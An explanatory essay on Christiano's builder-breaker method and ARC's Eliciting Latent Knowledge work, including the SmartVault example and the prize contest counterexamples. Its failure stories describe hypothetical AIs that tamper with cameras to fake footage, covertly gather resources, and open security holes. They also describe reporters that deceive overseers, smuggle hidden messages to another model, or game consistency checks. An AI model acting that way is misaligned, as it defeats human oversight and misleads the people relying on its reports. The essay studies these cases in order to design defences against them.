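# The builder-breaker method in AI alignment and whether worst-case solutions exist

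## What is the builder-breaker method?

The builder-breaker method is a way to research AI alignment with pen and paper, before anyone trains a model. The builder proposes a scheme for training an AI. The breaker looks for a plausible account of how that scheme could produce a dangerous AI. If the breaker finds one, the builder must try again. One person can play both parts. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, described doing this in *My research methodology* (2021), where he repeatedly thinks of an algorithm and then of a way it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the names "builder" and "breaker" that December. It presented the same routine as a game and applied it to the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

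### Alignment, competitiveness and the worst case

Christiano uses "alignment" in a fairly narrow sense. An AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. For example, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them still counts as aligned.

The method targets a severe kind of failure that Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. The term does not cover bad advice or honest mistakes. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing at alignment makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation. He thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent if humanity were certain to fail as badly as it could.

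A developer could avoid all these problems by never building a powerful AI, so the method has a second requirement that rules out this trivial solution. A scheme must be competitive, meaning that it should need little more computation than training the same AI without the scheme, and the resulting AI should be nearly as capable. The further a safe AI falls short of an unsafe one, the stronger the economic pressure on everyone to risk using the unsafe one.

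According to Christiano, most techniques for preventing egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise, and how they change as developers scale them up. He wants a scheme that works even in the "worst case", meaning however those facts turn out. A worst-case solution is a competitive training scheme for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. This is a weaker standard than proof, because it depends on whether people can come up with such a story after trying hard.

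Computer scientists use the phrase "worst case" a little differently. In the theory of algorithms, a worst case might be a particular graph on which a program runs slowly, and a theorist can write down every vertex and edge of it. Christiano's worst case is a way the world might be, which no one can describe completely. He concedes that the traditional theorist has better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

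Christiano allows that looking for a worst-case solution may make a hard problem impossible, but the approach has practical advantages. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will usually behave, so a researcher can test many ideas quickly. Toy examples count as evidence, because a worst-case solution has to work in those too. The researcher also doesn't need to forecast what future AI will look like. Christiano and colleagues also worry that a strategy that works on AI of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with too little warning for anyone to develop another.

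### The rules

A round goes roughly like this.

1. The researcher fixes an unaligned benchmark, meaning a concrete way to train a powerful AI with no guarantee that it will be safe. Any proposal has to match the benchmark's performance at similar cost.
2. The builder proposes a scheme. It can begin as a loose idea that covers a whole family of algorithms, in which case the breaker first tries to defeat the whole family at once.
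3. The breaker tells a failure story: a sequence of events in which the scheme yields an AI that is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
4. The builder can dispute the story by asking for more detail. The breaker fills it in until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or something people know about the world.
5. If the story holds together, the builder revises the scheme or replaces it. A builder who has run out of ideas goes back to the old failure stories and examines them more closely, and may end up adding an explicit assumption about the world that excludes some of them.

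The builder also has to give details. When the breaker cannot find a failure story for a vague scheme, the builder has to make the scheme more concrete, which makes it easier to break. In practice, neither side is fully precise. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it. If a vague failure story proved hard to make precise, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

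A builder who added assumptions freely could win any round, so Christiano makes each assumption explicit and says why it excuses the failure. A reader who doubts the assumption then knows which part of the scheme to distrust. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with comparable resources and aligned AI could use any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence.

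### One round, with cameras

In Christiano's first example, the benchmark is the opening proposal. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts by controlling motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted footage and rate how good each future looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. Once in use, the AI searches for plans that lead to footage people would rate highly.

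In the breaker's story, the predictive model may come to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would then gain influence in ways that the model can predict but a person watching the footage can't see. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction, which can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. Because the search looks only for highly rated footage, it settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and fakes the footage, even though no component has malfunctioned.

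Christiano tests whether the story still holds when he adds more detail. The AI might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human reviewer would recognise, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or perhaps the developers wanted help designing a computing cluster, and the AI corrupts the benchmarks they were using to measure the cluster's performance. One can also specify the planning algorithm, or the share of the budget spent on human ratings (he suggests 10 per cent). None of these details produces a contradiction. Christiano thought this kind of tampering was "pretty likely eventually", though far from certain and possibly a long way off, but the game only required that it could happen.

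Christiano and colleagues consider two of the builder's obvious replies in a very similar setting. One is to install more cameras, with some watching the others. That would make tampering harder, but whether it would be hard enough depends on how capable the AI is, and a worst-case scheme isn't allowed to rely on a fact like that. The other is to refuse to build AI that picks plans people cannot follow. If such planning turns out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build that AI anyway, so this reply fails on competitiveness. Christiano's own next step was to train AI assistants to point out consequences the raters missed. He then looked for a story in which the assistants miss them too.

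### What counts as plausible

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the builder has to show that the story is implausible.

Another commenter proposed a scale of five standards a researcher might apply before being satisfied with a scheme:

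- Naive: there is a story about how the scheme works.
- Typical-case: the researcher has tried hard to think of failures, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
- Worst-case: after the same effort, the researcher cannot think of any plausible failure.
- Ordinary paranoia: the researcher cannot think of any failure that is even logically and physically possible.
- Security mindset: on top of that, the researcher can write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

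The commenter placed Christiano at "worst-case". Christiano answered that he did not see much difference between that standard and ordinary paranoia. He said that as work on a scheme proceeds, the best remaining failure story should become less and less believable until it is obviously hopeless, and he felt no need to draw a line at any point along the way. He regarded the written argument as a later stage of the same work, when he expected experiments to be replacing theory. The December report leans towards the paranoid end. Christiano and colleagues write there that a scheme must not fail in any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely.

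Some stories are thrown out because they turn out to be impossible. Christiano gives an example aimed at a scheme that searches for models of the world a human can understand. In the story, the AI predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, and a human can't tell from the simulation where familiar objects are. This is impossible because the AI's own computer is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. But a model can be alien to people without simulating atoms, and the difficulty came back once Christiano changed the story to say only that the AI uses concepts lower-level or stranger than human ones.

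He also excludes stories that depend on the AI being too weak to, for example, speak a natural language or grasp roughly what people want. Christiano and colleagues also set aside the case of a model that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary techniques that discourage needlessly complicated solutions during training to deal with it.

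A breaker's failure story describes a possibility that a plan has not ruled out, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. The breaker claims only that reward alone cannot rule out such an AI, so a builder whose plan relies on reward has to explain what else would. A newcomer to the alignment literature could come away thinking that researchers confidently expect any AI trained by reward to wirehead. Demski also prefers to think of the game as cooperative. Both players want a sound plan, with the breaker mainly responsible for not accepting a bad one and the builder for not throwing away a good one.

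The standard still leaves a lot to judgement. Shah pointed out that one worry seems to apply to every scheme: developers cannot fully control what patterns of thought a network learns, or how those patterns will behave in circumstances nobody considered. Christiano answered that this worry alone is not a failure story, because a failure story has to end with something bad happening and explain how it happens. He would ask what kind of model the training produced, why it did well in training, and why it then does harm elsewhere. He might try to refute the story by finding another model that training would favour. But he can press for detail only a limited number of times before he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions about it. Two careful people could apparently disagree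 about whether the same failure story succeeds.

A commenter on Demski's post raised a more basic objection, that researchers who keep treating speculative dangers as settled may end up exploring only a tiny, contorted set of solutions, having discarded simple ones that experiments would have vindicated. On this view, researchers should often respond to a failure story by finding out under what conditions it would come true. Demski replied that the rules already let a builder answer a story with that sort of evidence. That seems right for Demski's version of the game, where the builder can argue that a failure is improbable. Such evidence helps much less in the worst-case version, where even an improbable failure counts against a proposal.

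### Two ways to win

Christiano counts two outcomes as success. The better one is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. The other is a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible. If every scheme has failed and the researcher has no new ideas, they try to combine the separate failure stories into one explanation, ideally built around a simple hard case in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Such an explanation would be bad news, but it could help researchers identify what extra facts about the world any working approach would have to rely on.

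Even the first kind of win would leave most of the work undone. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments, backed by some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Experiments could still reveal a failure that everyone had missed. They would also be needed to measure quantities the theory leaves open, above all the scheme's overhead, because an overhead of 1 per cent would make adoption far more likely than one of many times the original budget. Researchers would then have to write and debug the code, collect the data, and deal with the ways real training is messier than the benchmark. He guessed that this applied work would exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. He wanted the two to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

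He put the chance of finding a strategy that at least appears to work at 25 to 50 per cent. The method has no rule for when to stop. A researcher can go on breaking schemes for years without finding a scheme that holds up or an explanation of why none could, either of which would count as a win. That might happen because no worst-case solution exists, because the solution is hard to find, because few people have looked, or because the standard for a plausible failure story is so low that no scheme could survive.

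## What happened when the method was applied to eliciting latent knowledge?

In the round with the cameras, Christiano next proposed training AI assistants to point out consequences the human raters miss. One way to do this is iterated amplification, which splits a hard judgement into smaller questions, and splits those again, until a person can check each piece directly. AIs trained on the pieces then help people with the larger questions.

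Christiano breaks this scheme, and several related ones, in *My research methodology*. In his story, an AI learns to predict video through gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. This amounts to searching a huge range of possible models of the physical world and keeping a good one. That model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a hidden computer is running. The search takes far more work than a trained assistant can do when it answers a question, and it produces too many intermediate results for an assistant to memorise, so there seems to be no way to divide it among assistants. Developers who use the model to avoid falling behind their competitors may pick a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras, and amplification gives them no way to find out.

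Christiano turned to imitative generalization to close this gap. Developers search only through models that a person can use, perhaps with AI help, instead of letting gradient descent find any model that predicts well. They keep one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the data. Someone who can predict the video using a model they understand should also be able to use that model to tell whether the camera has been hacked.

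But suppose the best predictions come from a model built out of unfamiliar low-level parts, and the video can be computed directly from those parts. Adding a statement like "this pattern of parts is a person" then doesn't improve the predictions, and it makes the model longer and so less plausible at the outset. The search therefore leaves out the statements people need. In the original version of this story, the AI simulated every atom, which turned out to be impossible. Christiano thought the revised version, in which the AI's concepts are merely strange, could probably happen.

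Both schemes failed when an AI had a useful model of the world but people could not access what it contained. The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) addresses that problem in isolation.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. It plans like the AI in the camera example, so it too may choose actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions.

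The new idea is to ask the AI. If the predictor is right about what a hacked camera will show, something in its computation must reflect the hacking. If the people in charge asked "Is the diamond still in the room?" and got a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

Developers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in ordinary language. A solution to ELK is a competitive way to train this combined system so that it never gives an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one.

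Christiano and colleagues do not define what it means for an AI to "know" something. They count a failure only when the case is clear: the question is about something concrete, the AI understands the words, the answer is plainly wrong, and the AI's own predictions depend on the truth. For example, an AI meets all these conditions if it predicts convincing footage because it will replace the diamond with a fake, and then says the diamond is still there. They leave borderline cases for later because every scheme they had considered failed in clear cases.

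The obvious training scheme uses only questions people can answer with confidence. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering attempt is clumsy and easy to spot, and train the reporter on people's answers. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI is in charge and people can no longer tell what happened. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already has to infer what is happening, and putting that into words might be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

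For the breaker's reply, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

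- The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond, checks which of the human's categories they fall under, and reports that.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

When people label every training example correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and score equally well. If the AI later finds a way of tampering that no person would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, since even perfect labels would not make the direct translator score higher.

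Christiano and colleagues concede that real neural networks are not tidy Bayes nets. But it would be odd if a scheme failed on an AI that reasons this simply and worked on one with messier reasoning. They also tried other simple pictures of how an AI might think and found similar counterexamples in all of them.

### Better answers to train on

The builder first tries to find training cases where the two reporters disagree. A person could operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then provide the answers, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred security holes. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets this case wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

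The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough watcher, one who checks all hundred holes. This reporter matches the operator's answers throughout training and fails only when the AI later uses something humans don't understand at all, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

So the builder tries to extend human understanding. AI assistants could run experiments, propose theories and explain the results until people know what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. Their counterexample is a case where human-style science needs more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. The two acquire knowledge in different ways, and nothing guarantees that they need the same amount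 of computation. They compare training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation. A scheme has to be competitive, which limits how much computation it can use, so people may reach that limit while the predictor still knows things they do not. The reporter can then simulate people with the best understanding achievable within the limit.

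This counterexample depends on the budget. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published for a contest in early 2022, states that people could probably understand the missing facts with enough time or AI help. The budget also blocks the apparently simple fix of rewarding the predictor for thinking in human concepts. A reader suggested this fix in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, and another replied that the best predictor might be one nobody can understand, in which case a developer who insisted on human concepts would lose to one who did not.

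If gradient descent is so efficient, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. The builder therefore returns to imitative generalization. Developers search for the change to the human's Bayes net that most improves people's predictions, and people then use the new net to label the training data. The builder hopes that the change adds facts about transistors and keeps the variables for "diamond" and "robber". In the breaker's story, the best net has no such variables. People who adopt it can predict the footage very well but don't know how to use it to answer a question about a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or an AI uses to represent the world.

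They did not think this left the builder stuck. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us its code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns it into video. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching it to chairs and people might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. The builder still has to say how anyone would recognise the right match, which was the original problem.

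### Penalties on the reporter

Since both reporters can give the same answers throughout training, the builder looks at how they work internally. Developers can penalize reporters during training for having some internal feature, such as length or slowness. The builder must find a feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks.

Penalizing complexity looks promising because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people see the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator only needs a record of where to find each human concept in the predictor. But that record can grow with the predictor, even though the human's model stays the same size.

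As an example with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to write down, however large the predictor is, and the direct translator takes one bit for every 100 variables in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million bits | 10 million bits | Direct translator |
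| 1 billion | 10 million bits | 10 million bits | Tie |
| 10 billion | 100 million bits | 10 million bits | Human simulator |

Training minimises the error on the questions plus a penalty of λ times the reporter's length. Both reporters have zero error in training, so only their lengths matter. Raising λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it never changes which is smaller. Beyond a billion variables, the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

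The builder can narrow the goal and train a reporter that only answers questions about where diamonds are. Suppose this cuts the direct translator to a tenth of its length, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model. The two would then be equally long when the predictor has 10 billion variables instead of 1 billion, and the problem would return with a larger predictor.

Christiano and colleagues show that lengths can behave this way with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. People in the example see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or travel. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores how the objects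 behave, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator may be longer.

The builder can penalise running time instead. The predictor has already inferred what is going on, and the direct translator can reuse that inference, while the human simulator has to redo it from the video, within the human's model. The penalty would therefore favour the direct translator if the inference were hard enough, even though a bigger predictor may also take longer to translate. The breaker replies that the training questions might never require hard inference. Extremely hard problems, such as decoding an encrypted message without the key, may defeat the predictor as well, in which case they give the direct translator no advantage. This counterexample is weaker than the earlier ones because Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions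 that would make the direct translator sufficiently faster than the human simulator.

A refinement uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor produces the video last, and the human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. So the builder penalizes the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation the predictor needed to produce whatever the reporter looks at. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out the rip.

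In the breaker's version, a very competent robber first hacks the camera so that it will show the diamond forever, then steals the diamond only if the hack has worked. At the moment of the hack, it is still uncertain whether the diamond will be stolen, but already certain that people will think it is safe. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, so it reports that the diamond is safe sooner than an honest reporter could.

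The builder might also use the fact that a direct translator is specific to one predictor, like a dictionary for one language. The translator might check for a diamond by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. The human simulator only has to find the video, so it works with many predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. The breaker responds by describing a human simulator that has memorised what its own predictor looks like. This simulator makes a quick spot check and gives nonsense answers if anything is different, so it works with only one predictor and escapes the penalty. Memorising a huge predictor is easy if the predictor follows a short recipe, just as countless atoms all obey the same few laws.

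### Catching the reporter in a contradiction

The last proposal in the report's main sequence compares the reporter's answers across many situations. The human simulator handles each situation separately and gives whatever answer would convince a person, so its answers may be inconsistent.

Christiano and colleagues work through an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Overall, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera to hide the theft. But some plans have an innocent-looking feature that raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. People can see this feature but do not realise what it does.

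For those plans, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe. When the diamond does look safe, the human simulator reasons as a person would, that the vault working and something happening to the camera are equally likely explanations and that both together would be a strange coincidence. It therefore puts tampering and a successful defence at about 25 per cent each and almost never reports both, although they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time if they were unrelated. The direct translator puts tampering at 49 per cent and a successful defence at 1 per cent, with no such link between them. People who looked at many answers together could notice that, in the human simulator's answers, one event seemed to prevent the other for no good reason, and penalise the reporter for it.

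A dishonest reporter might then have to prepare for a vast number of possible comparisons. Christiano and colleagues draw a parallel with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A single witness under questioning can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two witnesses who cannot communicate need a story that fits every question either might get, which is much harder to construct if the story is false. The builder hopes that honesty becomes the policy that requires the least computation.

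The breaker's reporter starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for patterns that people would find suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove them. Adjusting them in the right direction requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. A model intermediate in size between the human's model and the predictor might be enough to provide it, although getting it seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. If the intermediate model were twice the size of the human's model, and the predictor were a trillion times that size, the reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still do less work than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues described their argument as "very far from watertight", and thought some consistency check might well give an honest reporter a large advantage.

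### The prize contest

ARC then held a public contest for proposals. Any proposal that handled all the known counterexamples would earn $5,000, even if ARC could break it with a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in a first round and paid eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals in all, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The judges were pleased with the quality, and several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered.

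Some people had suggested schemes even before the contest, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had answered a few of them in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One was to hide extra sensors from the predictor and show their readings to the people who label the data. The breaker replies that the human simulator can learn to predict those readings too. Another was to look for a short experiment that would expose any tampering. But an experiment can itself tamper with an untouched vault and produce alarming results, so a short alarming experiment is informative only if tampering from scratch takes longer. ARC imagined an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering so that undoing the work takes N steps. If N is 200, exposing the deception takes 200 steps, while fresh tampering in an untouched vault can take little more than 100, so the test makes the corrupted vault look safer than the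 untouched one.

Several families of contest entries failed because a dishonest reporter could satisfy the new measure directly:

- Some entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers vary when the footage stays the same, since the truth can vary in such cases. The judges described a reporter that treats the predictor's internal state as a random number and uses it to pick one of the situations that would fit the footage. Its answers vary a great deal and are no more truthful.
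- Others wanted to penalise a reporter if developers could easily turn it into a model of human behaviour. The human simulator's workings could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could reuse them.
- The family with the most prizewinners would reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter can smuggle information to the second AI in its choice of words. When entrants closed off that route, the judges moved the hidden message into facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.
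- Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, running the rest of the computation again, and checking that the other answers still make sense. In the counterexample, the reporter watches one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. When it finds them, it reads them as a message about which imaginary situation to describe, and makes up a consistent set of answers.

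Other entries relied on the predictor having a convenient structure. Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might cover the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the cover goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The human simulator's answer flips at that point, though the theft has hardly changed. The judges replied that small changes inside the predictor need not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

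Three other winning entries proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with a reporter adapted from the one before. An honest reporter for a simple predictor might be easy to find, and small updates might keep it honest. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. The counterexample is a predictor that at some point starts using a completely new way of predicting, giving it only a little weight at first. To cover it honestly, the reporter would need a whole new dictionary at once, and attaching a human simulator for that part may be easier. The reporter would then be honest about some things and simulate people about others.

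Some of the judges' counterexamples were weaker than others. Some entrants suggested compressing the predictor's state until it held enough information to answer questions, but not enough to work out what people would believe. ARC replied that the best compression might involve simulating people, but admitted it did not know whether any feasible computation could do this.

### Do the failures share one cause?

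The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that all its counterexamples depend on a mismatch between how the predictor and the human represent the world. It listed nine unfavourable conditions, including that translating the predictor's knowledge directly into human terms can be arbitrarily complex and slow, that simulating people is comparatively easy, and that some tampering leaves no trace people could ever find. A new proposal had to work when all nine held at once, or its proposer had to show that they could not. ARC also described the breaker's most general tactic, which is to suppose that "you get what you train for". The breaker imagines a reporter that optimises whatever the training measures and is honest only when honesty helps it do so.

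The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules helped to produce it. The breaker can reuse any condition that has worked before, and ARC told entrants in advance which conditions their proposals had to work under. We learn less from a hundred proposals that fail in the same imagined world than from a hundred that fail for independent reasons.

The shared cause comes close to a general argument against schemes that only improve the training answers. A reporter could learn to simulate whatever process produces the answers, no matter who provides them or what help they have. ARC suspected that nobody could solve ELK with better data alone. It saw one likely exception, using the AI itself to help check the answers so that gaming the checks would require too much computation.

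The breaker has no equally general argument against schemes that look inside the reporter. Shortness, speed and early answers can each accompany honesty, and for each one the breaker had to describe a different predictor in which it does not. To show that worst-case ELK is impossible, the breaker would need a single hard case, or a recipe for producing one, that defeats every such feature. Christiano and colleagues did not think anyone had found this. They had at first believed that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator. By the end of the report, several of their techniques seemed to provide one in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty.

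The nine conditions also may not all be able to hold at once. Under one of them, the predictor has a shorter description than the human's model of the world. But a good predictor must foresee what the people in the room will do, so it must contain a good deal of human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would help the builder, since either reporter could account for the human part of the predictor equally well, but they said the question was not completely settled.

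All this looks more like a missing idea than an impossibility, and the report roughly describes what is missing. People believe that objects fall when dropped, and both reporters will give answers that fit this belief. The direct translator's answers fit because something in the predictor corresponds to falling objects, while the human simulator's fit because it looks for a story that people would find consistent. A developer who could trace the reason the answers fit together might be able to tell the two reporters apart even when all their answers are the same. Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach they were most excited about, but admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" is or what to do with one. ARC later built its plan for ELK around a related idea, set out in its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, that tampering produces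 good-looking footage by a different mechanism from the normal one.

Even that idea might not be enough, because all these rounds concern a predictor that only draws inferences from a fixed model of the world. A more advanced AI might train new models while it works, or make plans in order to predict better, and each of those inner processes could hold knowledge that the outer reporter misses. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether the mismatch of concepts made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

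## Why would anyone expect a worst-case solution to exist?

By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had a failure story for every scheme they had considered, yet Christiano still thought he had a fair chance of finding one that would hold up. His bet combines four claims:

1. A worst-case solution exists. Some training scheme avoids egregious misalignment, whatever neural networks turn out to be like.
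2. The solution is compact. It rests on a few ideas, and people can state and examine it on paper.
3. A small group can find it in time, before anyone builds an AI dangerous enough to need it.
4. It is competitive, so developers would give up little by using it.

Christiano's definition of a worst-case solution already includes competitiveness, but evidence that a scheme is safe or simple may give little reason to think it is competitive. On AXRP, for example, he described a version of imitative generalization in which gradient descent writes a reference manual for people instead of adjusting a network's weights. People could read the manual in plain text and decide how to use it. But he thought that text could not hold everything a large network knows, and that searching for a good manual would be much harder than training the network. Such a scheme might be safe and simple but uncompetitive.

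*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes ARC, then about a year old, as Christiano and one colleague, Mark Xu, and explains that the contest was mostly a way to find people to hire. Christiano said on AXRP that if the theoretical work was going nowhere, he would probably know by the end of 2022 and could then wind it down.

AI might eventually do some of the search for a worst-case solution. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and less optimistic about what it calls conceptual research. A builder-breaker round depends on judging whether a story is plausible, so it probably counts as conceptual research.

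### Compact schemes and worst-case schemes

A scheme can be compact without working in the worst case. TIME explains reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a few sentences: people rank an AI's responses by how helpful they are, and the AI learns to produce responses that it predicts people will rate highly. Christiano, whom TIME names as one of RLHF's principal architects, broke a scheme that relies on much the same idea in his camera example. RLHF can still be useful, because the situation in a failure story may never arise. The Alignment Research Center said the same about the schemes it broke while working on ELK.

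Nobody has an example of the reverse in alignment, but it is easy to imagine one. Suppose that neural networks can represent the world in, say, 5,000 fundamentally different ways, and that each needs its own method of translation into human terms. A scheme containing all 5,000 methods would let people find out what any network knows, so it would work in the worst case. But it would be a long tail of separate fixes with no general idea behind them, too large for anyone to keep in mind, let alone check on paper.

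Some doubts about compactness come from considering a broader problem. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against the plan of building an expert AI researcher and having it solve alignment. The dangers it lists include deliberate misuse, misinformation, social upheaval and AIs that cause harm on their own. It is hard to believe that a few ideas could deal with all of these. Christiano's target, egregious misalignment, is much narrower, so a compact solution is at least easier to imagine.

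### Why the method can find only compact schemes

A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that the bet has a familiar logical form. It says that there exists a scheme x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y. Computer scientists have a standard way to attack statements like this:

1. Pick any x, and start an empty list of hard worlds.
2. Look for a world in which x fails. If there isn't one, stop, because x is a solution.
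3. Otherwise, add that world to the list, find a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

This is useful because nobody has to deal with all schemes and all worlds at once. Step 2 requires only one bad world, and step 3 requires only one scheme that handles a finite list of worlds.

But if the only solution were the one with 5,000 translation methods, the builder would have to assemble it one method at a time, adding a new one whenever the breaker described a network that represents the world in a new way. At one round a week, this would take about 96 years. After 4,999 rounds the scheme would cover almost everything, but it would still count as a failure, just as it did in the first week, because the breaker could still describe a case in which it fails.

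The search can end in a reasonable time only if a scheme designed for the first few dozen hard worlds also works in worlds nobody has listed, which requires a general idea that covers them all. A long scheme would also be difficult to attack, because the breaker has to trace what the scheme would do in a particular case, and nobody could trace how thousands of parts interact. The breaker might then find no failure story only because the scheme was too complicated to follow.

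The builder can make some repairs. On AXRP, Christiano described reducing each failure story to the simplest conditions that lead to disaster, then designing an algorithm for that case alone. He and his colleagues kept a library of training objectives and an inventory of hard cases, so an idea that handled one case could be useful later. After each success, he would review all the cases and ask whether one algorithm could do the right thing in every one. In 2021 this last step was mostly a formality, because he usually went back to looking for another case the algorithms couldn't handle.

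So a partial fix can be an ingredient, but the builder wins only when the ingredients combine into something people can examine as a whole. The rules allow a scheme with a dozen parts. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that his approach would need help from more ordinary measures, such as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make an AI misbehave and train it not to. The method's limit is therefore somewhat flexible, although I doubt anyone could extend it to thousands of parts.

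Adding assumptions does not change this much. One assumption might make the problem much smaller by excluding thousands of hard worlds at once. But the builder has to state and defend each assumption, so a scheme that needs a thousand unrelated assumptions is no more compact than one with a thousand fixes. Christiano is comfortable with an assumption about the environment, such as that no single decision can do catastrophic damage. He is much less comfortable assuming that some part of the algorithm will work, because researchers then tend to push most of the difficulty into that part.

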